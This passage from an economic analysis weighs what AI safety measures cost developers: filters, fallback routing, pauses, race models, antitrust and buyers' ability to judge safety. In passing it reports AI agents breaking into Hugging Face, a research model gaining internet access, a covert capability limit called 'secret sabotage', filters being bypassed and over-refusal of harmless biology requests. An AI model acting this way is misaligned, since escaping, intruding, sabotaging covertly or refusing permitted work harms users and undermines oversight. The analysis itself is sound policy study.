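A developer can also pass a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Filters flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered them instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Customers still received an answer, so their loss was the difference in quality between the two models.

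Some customers lost much more than others. Most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a biologist who chose Fable 5 was mostly using Opus 4.8. The fallback also caused trouble for independent testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The article also points out that testing the model without its filters would not have helped, because the public could not use that version.

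Anthropic accepted this loss of usefulness because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). After the launch, it rewrote the biology filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter. By August 7, it had cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted, so most of the original loss of usefulness remained for drug developers.

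In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved people from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the filters. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. It lost sales in those weeks because the government considered its safeguards too weak, so the lost sales shouldn't be counted as a cost of having safeguards. The filter that Anthropic added in response did increase that cost, since it flagged more harmless coding requests.

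The angriest reaction concerned a restriction that customers could not see. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical description of Fable 5, which explained that the model would become less effective at requests about building advanced AI models, without the user being told. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage". Anthropic made the restriction visible within days and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reports that these requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. The episode suggests that the backlash to a restriction depends partly on whether the developer discloses it, and disclosure uses almost no computing power.

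Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In September Anthropic announced that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's revenue growth of "only" 45% in the third quarter partly to Fable's rules on storing customer data, along with Astra's quality and the unpopularity of several other Claude models. Neither account gives the number of customers who left because of safety measures, so the loss to rivals, *M*, remains unknown.

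Anthropic sells the same underlying model with some filters removed, under the name Mythos 5, at the same price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This is close to the ideal experiment, in which one model is offered both with and without its filters. But Anthropic decides who may buy Mythos 5, so the equal prices don't measure what an ordinary customer would pay to avoid the filters.

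### Testing, security and compliance

Estimates of testing costs depend mostly on what they include. To test the prototype of its 2025 filter, Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to try to get past it and paid them $95,000 in total. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the work, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The payments therefore averaged about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across that range. Anthropic paid mainly for successful attempts, so many participants must have earned little or nothing. The $95,000 excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programme and the computing power it used.

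At the other extreme, the essay on AI safety and the race with China allows $25 million a year for one company's tests for dangerous abilities, more than 250 times what Anthropic paid its outside testers. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic's was prize money for testing a single filter and the $25 million is meant to pay for a whole department.

Neither figure covers the work that continues after a release. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new ways to bypass its filters, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Keeping promises like these can easily cost more than the original tests, because they last as long as the model is on sale.

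The cost of protecting model weights is difficult to separate from the cost of ordinary security. Restricting which software staff can install protects a company's weights, its customers' data and its trade secrets. Most businesses of Anthropic's size would pay for some of this protection anyway. Only the extra protection counts as a cost of AI safety, and estimating it requires judging what the company would otherwise have done.

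Estimates of a law's cost raise the same difficulty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, manage serious risks and keep them secure. Several companies were already doing much of this voluntarily. If a developer spends $20 million a year on what such a law requires, but would have spent $18 million without it, then compliance costs $20 million and the law adds $2 million. Opponents of the law can truthfully cite the first figure and supporters the second. The two figures would be the same for a rival that had done nothing before.

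### Safety spending in company accounts

A developer's audited accounts normally don't show what its safety measures cost, because they group spending by type, such as computing or research, rather than by purpose. Anthropic filed its prospectus for a sale of shares in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), computing and infrastructure took 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year, down from 160% in 2025. That is about $7.8 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. A total like this combines the electricity for a misuse filter with the electricity for training the next model.

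The accounts can still give a rough upper limit. If the whole $7.8 billion had gone on serving customers, a filter that added 1% would have cost about $77 million in those six months. One that added 23.7% would have cost about $1.5 billion, almost as much as the company's adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the same period. Some of the computing power certainly went on training, so both true costs would be lower. The comparison with profit helps explain why Anthropic's engineers worked so hard to make the filter cheaper.

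The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures as $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. These totals don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety, or whether it spent more than Anthropic.

A company also has an incentive to make safety look cheap in a prospectus, whereas it has an incentive to make safety look expensive when it opposes a rule. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety. The filing does discuss the consequences of too little safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) notes its warnings about harm to people and costly consequences for the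 company. Those warnings may help an investor judge the risk, but they won't help a competitor work out whether it can afford a safety measure such as a filter.

### What rivals can compare

The best comparison is between the running costs of misuse filters, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind express them differently. Anthropic gives its filter's cost as a percentage of the cost of running the model it protects. Google DeepMind gives the cost of its combined system as a fiftieth of what Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost as a filter on its own. If Flash costs as much to check a request as to answer one, the combined system would add 2% to the cost of running Flash. The true figure is probably lower, because checking a request usually takes less computing than answering it. The two developers' filters, one for weapons and the other for hacking, therefore seem to add only a percent or two to running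 costs.

Refusals are easier for outsiders to check, because anyone with access can send several models the same requests. *BioFirewall* did this with three of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the dangerous biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, so biologists using it were losing much more work for little or no extra caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence, harmful or not, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that a filter is good. Running the same test on models from OpenAI and Google would show much about how their refusals compare.

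Developers' own refusal figures are much less comparable. Even Anthropic's figures use three different measures: the increase in refused conversations, the share of traffic flagged, and the share of sessions with a fallback. A session can contain hundreds of requests, so a 5% rate per session could mean a far lower rate per request.

The first of the six conditions, that several firms try the measure, holds for misuse filters, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run. However, all three use a cheap first check to decide what a more expensive one should examine, so their results are better evidence of what that design costs than of what the alternatives would cost. The second condition, that the results become visible, holds for computing costs at Anthropic and partly at Google DeepMind. It mostly fails for staff time, weight security and legal compliance, where a rival can learn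 little except by hiring the other company's staff.

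## Why the cost to one developer differs from the cost to all

If a developer adopts a safety measure alone, its losses include the profit on customers who leave for rivals but might come back once those rivals adopt the measure too. Even with perfect accounts, the developer therefore could not work out from its own losses what the measure would cost the whole industry.

### A measure that costs 25 or 5

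Suppose two developers, A and B, each make a profit of 100. A safety measure costs each of them 5 in staff, computing power and lost usefulness. Some customers dislike the measure, and if A adopts it alone, customers worth another 20 in profit move to B, so A's unilateral cost is 25. If B then adopts the measure too, those customers have no reason to stay with B, and they return to A. Each firm makes 95, so the joint cost is 10, or 5 per firm.

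Now suppose customers like the measure, and A wins customers worth 10 from B by adopting it. A spends 5 and earns 10 more, so it is 5 better off. Once B copies A, the customers go back to B, and each firm again makes 95.

| | Neither adopts | Only A adopts | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers dislike the measure | A 100, B 100 | A 75, B 120 | A 95, B 95 |
| Customers like the measure | A 100, B 100 | A 105, B 90 | A 95, B 95 |

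Watching B as well wouldn't correct the mistake that an observer would make from watching A. If customers dislike the measure, B's profit falls from 120 to 95 when it follows A, so B also records a loss of 25. A legislator who added the two honestly reported losses would get 50, five times the true joint cost. If customers like the measure, B's profit rises from 90 to 95 when it follows. Both firms can truthfully say that adopting the measure raised their profit, although their combined profit is 10 lower than before either adopted it.

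An observer who could see both firms' profits could separate the measure's resource cost from the effect of customers switching firms. When A adopts the measure alone, combined profits fall from 200 to 195, whether A gains or loses customers. The drop of 5 is A's resource cost, because one firm's gain in customers cancels out the other's loss. This works only if a customer is worth the same to both firms, no customers leave for a third firm, and nothing else changes in the meantime. AI companies change their models and prices so often that an observer could rarely make this calculation from their accounts.

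An advantage in hiring can disappear in the same way as an advantage with customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want the job. If the candidates are sincere, Anthropic gains staff by adopting the practice first and loses that advantage when others copy it. Its early hiring success would then make the practice look less costly than it is for the industry as a whole.

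Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. The profits in the table create this dilemma only if the firms also care about the danger, because both earn more when neither adopts the measure than when both do. Suppose customers dislike the measure, and each firm that adopts it makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to A and 4 to B. If both adopt it, each has 95 in profit and 8 in safety, or 103 in all, compared with 100 if neither does. But a firm that drops the measure while its rival keeps it has 120 in profit and 4 in safety, or 124, and a firm that adopts it alone has only 79. So neither adopts it, although both would be glad to if the other were certain to do the same.

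### Launching too early or too late

Delay is harder to analyse than a filter, because a developer that waits may learn something from a rival that launches first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies with similar AI products that may turn out to be unsafe. Each company can launch now, or test its product for one period and launch later. A launch immediately reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the company withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. Companies that launch together share the market equally. A company that launches a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

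An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. The whole market is worth 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe launch costs 1,000 in liability, which the companies split if both launch. The products have a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a flaw in one is always present in the other. Testing finds every flaw, and a company that launches first keeps 70% of the market.

If both launch now, there is a 90% chance that each earns 50 twice and a 10% chance that each loses 500, for an average profit of 40 each. If both wait, they never launch an unsafe product, and each has a 90% chance of earning 50 once, for an average of 45. If only A launches now, A averages 53 and B averages 27.

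| | B launches now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches now | A 40, B 40 | A 53, B 27 |
| A waits | A 27, B 53 | A 45, B 45 |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and make 40 each, although they would make 45 each if both waited. A company that waited while its rival launched would lose 13, and observers would conclude that caution is expensive. But the cost of a joint delay is negative, since it would leave each company 5 better off.

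The result depends on how much of the market the first company keeps. If that share is below about 56% and the other numbers stay the same, both companies wait. Between about 56% and 61%, each company launches early if it expects the other to, and otherwise waits. Choi and colleagues call an early launch of this kind a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. They expect early developers to have an advantage because users' data improves their models, better models help them build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch. The advantage is probably smaller for a model that businesses use through a programming interface than for a personal assistant that has learned its owner's habits over a year.

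Companies can also wait too long. Suppose that the chance of a flaw is 15% and that testing finds only 70% of flaws. If both companies launch now, each makes 10 on average. If both wait, each makes only about 4, because an unsafe product may get through the tests. A company that launches alone loses 5.5 on average, while its rival watches what happens, copies only a success, and makes 25.5. Neither wants to go first, so both wait. This costs each company about 6 compared with both launching, even though a company gains 15.5 by waiting when its rival launches.

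"Too long" here means too long for the companies' profits. If a disaster would do far more harm to society than the companies would have to pay for, and the future counts about as much as the present, Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when both wait. They would use liability to bring the companies' interests closer to society's. In their model, companies should pay for less than the full harm because they don't receive all the benefits of a safe product either. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, companies should pay for a quarter of the harm. Liability alone doesn't stop the race, so the researchers also favour reducing the advantage of launching first. Where governments can't do that, Choi and colleagues suggest direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

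### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are more dangerous than one or many. In this model, each developer decides how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but if any developer exceeds an unknown limit, all of them suffer a catastrophe. Restraint uses no resources and only lowers a developer's chance of beating its rivals, so it would cost the developers nothing if they all held back equally.

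Writing *x* for the freedom a developer allows, *F* for the chance of catastrophe and *V* for the value of winning, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1, its expected payoff is

(1 − *F*) × (its chance of winning) × *V* − *F*.

*F* depends only on the largest *x* that any developer chooses, so a developer that is more cautious than its most reckless rival can become as strong as that rival without adding danger. All the developers therefore end up at the same level, and the one that most wants to win sets that level.

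Suppose that winning is worth a tenth of what the keenest developer would lose in a catastrophe, and that making a product 1% stronger improves its odds against any given rival by 3%. If the risk rises in proportion to the freedom allowed, two developers settle at a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, and three at 6.1%. A lone developer would take no risk. If the same 1% advantage improved the odds by 35%, two developers would accept a 42% chance of catastrophe. These figures are for the safest stable outcome. It is also always stable for every developer to be completely reckless, because one cautious developer among reckless ones reduces its own chances of winning without making anyone safer.

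A third competitor lowers the risk because a small improvement is less likely to decide a contest among more developers, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. Polborn's formula overstates this drop when there are many developers. With ten, it gives a risk of 2.6%, but at that level any one developer would gain by roughly doubling the freedom it allows. Requiring that no developer can gain from a large change or a small one gives a risk of about 3.4%, which is still half the risk with two developers.

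Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about additional competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote more to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

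When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer because firms spend part of the extra on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

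The two models differ on the effect of additional competitors because they describe different contests. In Polborn's model, developers all have a product and compete over whose is strongest, so more competitors reduce the reward for being slightly ahead. In the later model, firms compete to finish first, so more rivals make each firm more likely to lose if it spends time on safety. Decisions about how much a chatbot may help with chemistry look more like Polborn's contest, because customers compare products that are on sale at the same time, while decisions about when to train the next AI model look more like a race. A regulator therefore can't tell from the number of AI companies alone whether competition is making them less careful.

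Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask instead what happens when computing power becomes more expensive. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly more computing power improves the results. *θ* measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*, and less safe if *θ* is smaller.

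Suppose that *α* and *β* are both one half, so the dividing line is 1. If *θ* is 1.5 and a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16%, so a higher price for computing power helps. If *θ* is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by about 19%, and a higher price does harm. Jensen and colleagues found that this rule held when they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, but they did not prove it.

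They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because rivals who are only slightly behind may catch up by cutting safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, concludes that changing the price of computing power is not an especially promising policy. It favors discounts for developers who pass a safety audit, which would reduce the unilateral cost of being careful without also making carelessness cheaper.

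In both this model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can increase or reduce danger. In this model the effect depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as AI models improve, and in theirs it depends on how many firms there are. Nobody has measured *θ* for current AI models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anthropic in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly with size, but those models were far weaker than today's. None of the four theoretical models can be used to estimate what a real developer would lose to its rivals, but they show why that loss may be a poor estimate of the joint cost.

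### What the pauses and delays of 2026 revealed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped commitments that included a promise to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The decision reflects what Anthropic expected a pause to cost in bad circumstances, not a measured loss. Such a promise is riskier than a single delay, because the pause has no fixed length and may become necessary just as a rival is about to overtake the developer. The decision is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a short pause, and no evidence about the cost if everyone paused.

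The decision also seems to conflict with a result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it is only weak evidence against their model. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and everyone may benefit. Anthropic's rivals did not slow down, but its promise had always included an escape clause, so they had little reason to treat it as binding.

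After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training, according to Axios. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in August, along with new security controls. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

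These pauses show that OpenAI preferred losing up to two weeks of work at a time to carrying on as before, but not that it would accept the same loss purely to protect other people. A model that escapes its test environment can damage OpenAI's computers and expose the company to lawsuits, so OpenAI itself received part of the benefit of stopping. The pauses were also too short for an outsider to separate their effect on sales from the effects of everything else that happened that autumn. They are better evidence that a developer can stop for a few days and stay in business than of how much stopping costs.

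Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is more informative because, according to the company, no incident forced it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running its most advanced models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic gave up the work on new abilities that these employees would otherwise have done. Their salaries were not an added cost, since Anthropic would have paid them anyway.

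Anthropic's current models stayed on sale throughout, so it would lose only the extra profit from the new model. Even if the new model would have doubled Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit of about $1.85 billion from the day of its launch, a six-week delay would cost about $850 million, not counting any customers permanently lost to rivals. The launch may also be delayed by less than the training was. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but neither gives a figure for what this delay cost.

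The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate concerns technical progress, not sales, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial. A developer can lose six weeks of sales from a new model while its research falls only a few days behind. But if the estimate is roughly right, the delay was easier for Anthropic to bear partly because its research slowed so little. The cost of the delay would then be a poor guide to the cost of a full pause in research.

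Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). If the delay caused the rise, investors judged its unilateral cost to be negative, as in the example where customers like the measure. However, Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as a proposal for laws that would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before. The delay could therefore have been costly but lowered the share price by less than other news raised it.

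The same essay contains a better clue to how the two costs differ. Amodei proposes a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. On its own, Anthropic will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It presumably expects that waiting 60 days alone, rather than 14, would lose it a good deal of ground to its rivals. But it may also want to try the idea on a small scale first, so the 46-day gap doesn't measure that loss.

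*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These delays are longer than a single wait because researchers would get each new model late. They are still modest because research would continue in the meantime with the best earlier model, which is only slightly weaker.

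Nobody has yet observed the joint cost of a delay, because the leading companies have not all agreed to delay together. If they did, the main cost would be a longer wait for better models, though developers outside the agreement would gain ground. According to the announcement that StanislavKrym reproduces, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going and a joint six-week delay slowed American progress by the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

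### Why companies cannot simply agree

In the opening example, A and B could each reduce their cost from 25 to 5 by agreeing to adopt the measure together. Antitrust law makes such agreements risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise not to launch a product before a certain date restricts what customers can buy. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has raised as a possibility.

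A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence and left it to Congress to decide whether an industry should be exempt. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

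Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements, since carmakers have colluded to hold back cleaner technology. They also can't use profits to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. In the launch example, the two companies each make 45 if both wait and 40 if both race, so an agreement to wait makes them both safer and richer. Companies that wanted only to save money on training and sell their old models for longer would sign the same agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Limiting the exemption to particular safety measures and having a government agency monitor the talks would answer part of that objection, but the agency would have to understand the measures well enough to notice when companies were using safety as an excuse.

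Some forms of cooperation restrict competition much less than others. Companies that use the same test for whether a model helps with bomb-making can still choose their own prices and launch dates, but if they agree on a launch date, they give up one of the main ways they compete. A company that privately tells its rivals about its current costs and release plans also makes it easier for them all to raise prices or slow down together. Publishing a method for everyone, as Anthropic did with its cheaper misuse filter, carries less risk and also lets regulators see the figures.

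A law that imposes the same measure on every developer removes the need for a private agreement. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support such rules partly because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This selfish motive doesn't make the rules a bad idea, but it means that a company's support for a law is no evidence that it would bear the cost of adopting the measure alone.

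A national law leaves the same problem between countries. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Fudan University summarises a proposal for a pause that would apply only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. Without such checks, a laboratory might stop because it believed the others would share the cost, and later find that its rivals had carried on.

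## Whether customers can tell a safer product and will pay for it

Whether a safety measure drives customers away or attracts them depends partly on whether they can recognise the safer product.

### When buyers cannot tell

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that sellers of good products may leave a market if buyers can't tell good from bad. His main example was used cars, but the reasoning applies equally to AI models. Suppose a safe model costs 12 to supply and an unsafe one costs 10. Buyers would pay 13 for a model they knew to be safe and 10.50 for one they knew to be unsafe. If half the models are safe and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average, 11.75. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe model, so developers of safe models leave the market or start supplying unsafe ones. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models remain, and pay no more than 10.50.

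Buyers in this example would gladly have paid 2.50 extra for safety that costs only 2, so an observer would be wrong to conclude from the careful developers' failure that safety was too expensive or that customers didn't want it. The careful developers could cover their costs if more than 60% of models were safe, because the average would then be above 12. But any one of them could save 2 by leaving out the safety work without losing a sale, so the share of safe models would tend to fall.

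Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, since the driver knows the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. Some safety properties of AI are easier to judge. A user soon notices how often a model refuses harmless requests, and a lawyer who checks citations will notice when the model invents a case.

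Most protection against serious harm from AI is a credence good. A customer can't see how well a developer guards its model weights, whether a stranger could trick the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or whether the model would behave differently if it detected no monitoring. Years of satisfactory use reveal little about these protections, because failures are rare and mostly hurt other people. An auditor or insurer can judge some of these protections for the buyer.

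### What a good reputation adds to the price

Careful sellers can survive if buyers discover poor quality eventually, but they have to charge more than their costs. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, derives the price:

*p* = *c*(*q*) + *r*[*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)]

Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of supplying quality *q*, *q*₀ is the lowest quality on the market, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to detect a drop in quality.

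With the costs of 12 and 10 from the earlier example and an *r* of 10%, the safe product sells for 12.20. An honest seller makes 0.20 in every period. It could instead supply the unsafe version once at the same price, make 2.20, and leave before buyers found out. But earning 0.20 every period forever, starting now, is also worth 2.20 at 10% interest, so the seller gains nothing by cheating. If *r* is 100%, the price has to be 14 to keep the seller honest.

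Competition doesn't remove this premium. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell its first safe product for 10, the price of an unsafe one, and lose 2. The premiums it earns later only repay that loss with interest.

So even when reputation works perfectly, the price gap between the safe and unsafe products is larger than the cost of safety. The gap is 2.20 in the first case and 4 in the second, although safety costs 2 in both. In this model the gap is always 1 + *r* times the cost of safety, so an observer who knew *r* could calculate that cost from the prices.

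An *r* of 100% is quite possible for AI safety. At 7% interest a year, buyers would have to take about ten years to notice poor quality. *r* is also 100% if interest is 10% per period and buyers have only a one in ten chance of noticing the problem in each period, so the price is again 14. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers could never detect poor quality, no premium would be high enough to keep sellers honest, and the market would unravel as Akerlof described.

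A minimum standard reduces the premium because sellers gain less by cheating. If the law raised the cost of the cheapest permitted version from 10 to 11, the price of the safe product at an *r* of 100% would fall from 14 to 13. Buyers who wanted the old cheap version would be worse off.

Shapiro leaves out guarantees on the ground that they are always incomplete, but AI companies do offer them. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that some companies, to keep up sales, have promised business customers unlimited compensation for certain losses. Such a promise makes carelessness expensive for the seller, but only when it causes losses that the contract covers and the customer can prove.

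### Buyers who are about to leave

Even customers who can judge safety perfectly may not get all the safety they would pay for. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a firm with some control over its price responds to the customers on the verge of leaving rather than to the average customer.

Suppose a developer sells to 50 hospitals and 50 hobbyists at one price, which is the most the hobbyists will pay. A safety measure would cost the developer 2 per customer and is worth 5 to each hospital and 1 to each hobbyist, so the total benefit is 300 and the total cost is 200. If the developer wants to keep the hobbyists, it can raise the price by only 1. That brings in 100, which doesn't cover the cost, so it leaves the measure out. Adding the measure, raising the price by 5 and losing the hobbyists would increase its profit only if it had been making less than 3 on each hobbyist.

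The developer could sell the hospitals a safer version at a higher price. This works for measures like stricter data storage, which it can supply to one customer at a time, but not for guarding model weights, which protects every customer. The developer will err in the other direction, providing more safety than its average customer would pay for, if the customers most likely to leave are the ones who care most about safety. Either way, a developer's refusal to adopt a measure is poor evidence that its customers as a whole value the measure at less than it costs.

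### Why sellers disclose safety and why they often don't

A careful seller can publish proof that its product is safer. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that nearly all sellers would do so if proof cost nothing. If ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10 and all keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with 6 or more gain by publishing. The average of those still silent is then 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer, which gains nothing by publishing, is still silent.

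The argument fails if buyers don't notice when a seller withholds information, or notice but aren't suspicious. It also depends on a score that everyone accepts. AI developers publish plenty of test results, but each mostly chooses its own tests, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers and rivals. Tomei and colleagues recommend standardised disclosures, which would at least make omissions easier to notice.

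Some good sellers choose not to disclose their quality. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to show their hygiene grades, found that the better A restaurants tended not to show them, while the worse As and better Bs did. *Incomplete Disclosure* explains this as countersignalling, in which the best restaurants show confidence by not trying to prove their quality. A customer who took silence as a bad sign would have avoided some of the cleanest restaurants.

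### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County provided a good test of what happens when customers suddenly learn how safe restaurants are. Health inspectors had scored its restaurants out of 100 for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a grade: A for a score of 90 or more, B for the 80s and C for the 70s. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card, and others let the owner decide.

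In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They compared each restaurant with its own earlier record and, for the revenue analysis, used restaurants still waiting for a first graded inspection as a control group. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by about 1% at C restaurants.

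Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.25 points where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. The small difference seems to support Grossman and Milgrom. But most cities made display compulsory within the year, and owners in the others may have been preparing for the same requirement.

The revenue figures also give a rough upper limit on what hygiene cost. An average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A meant roughly $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. An owner who cleaned up to get an A presumably expected the work to cost less than the profit on the extra sales. Some of those sales probably came from restaurants with worse grades, and would have disappeared if every restaurant had earned an A.

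Jin and Leslie also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which they used to argue that kitchens had become cleaner and inspectors had not just become more generous. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, checked this result with data going back to 1983. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and cases were already falling. The original method produced the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

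In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie accept that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, though it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, since it affected the whole region.

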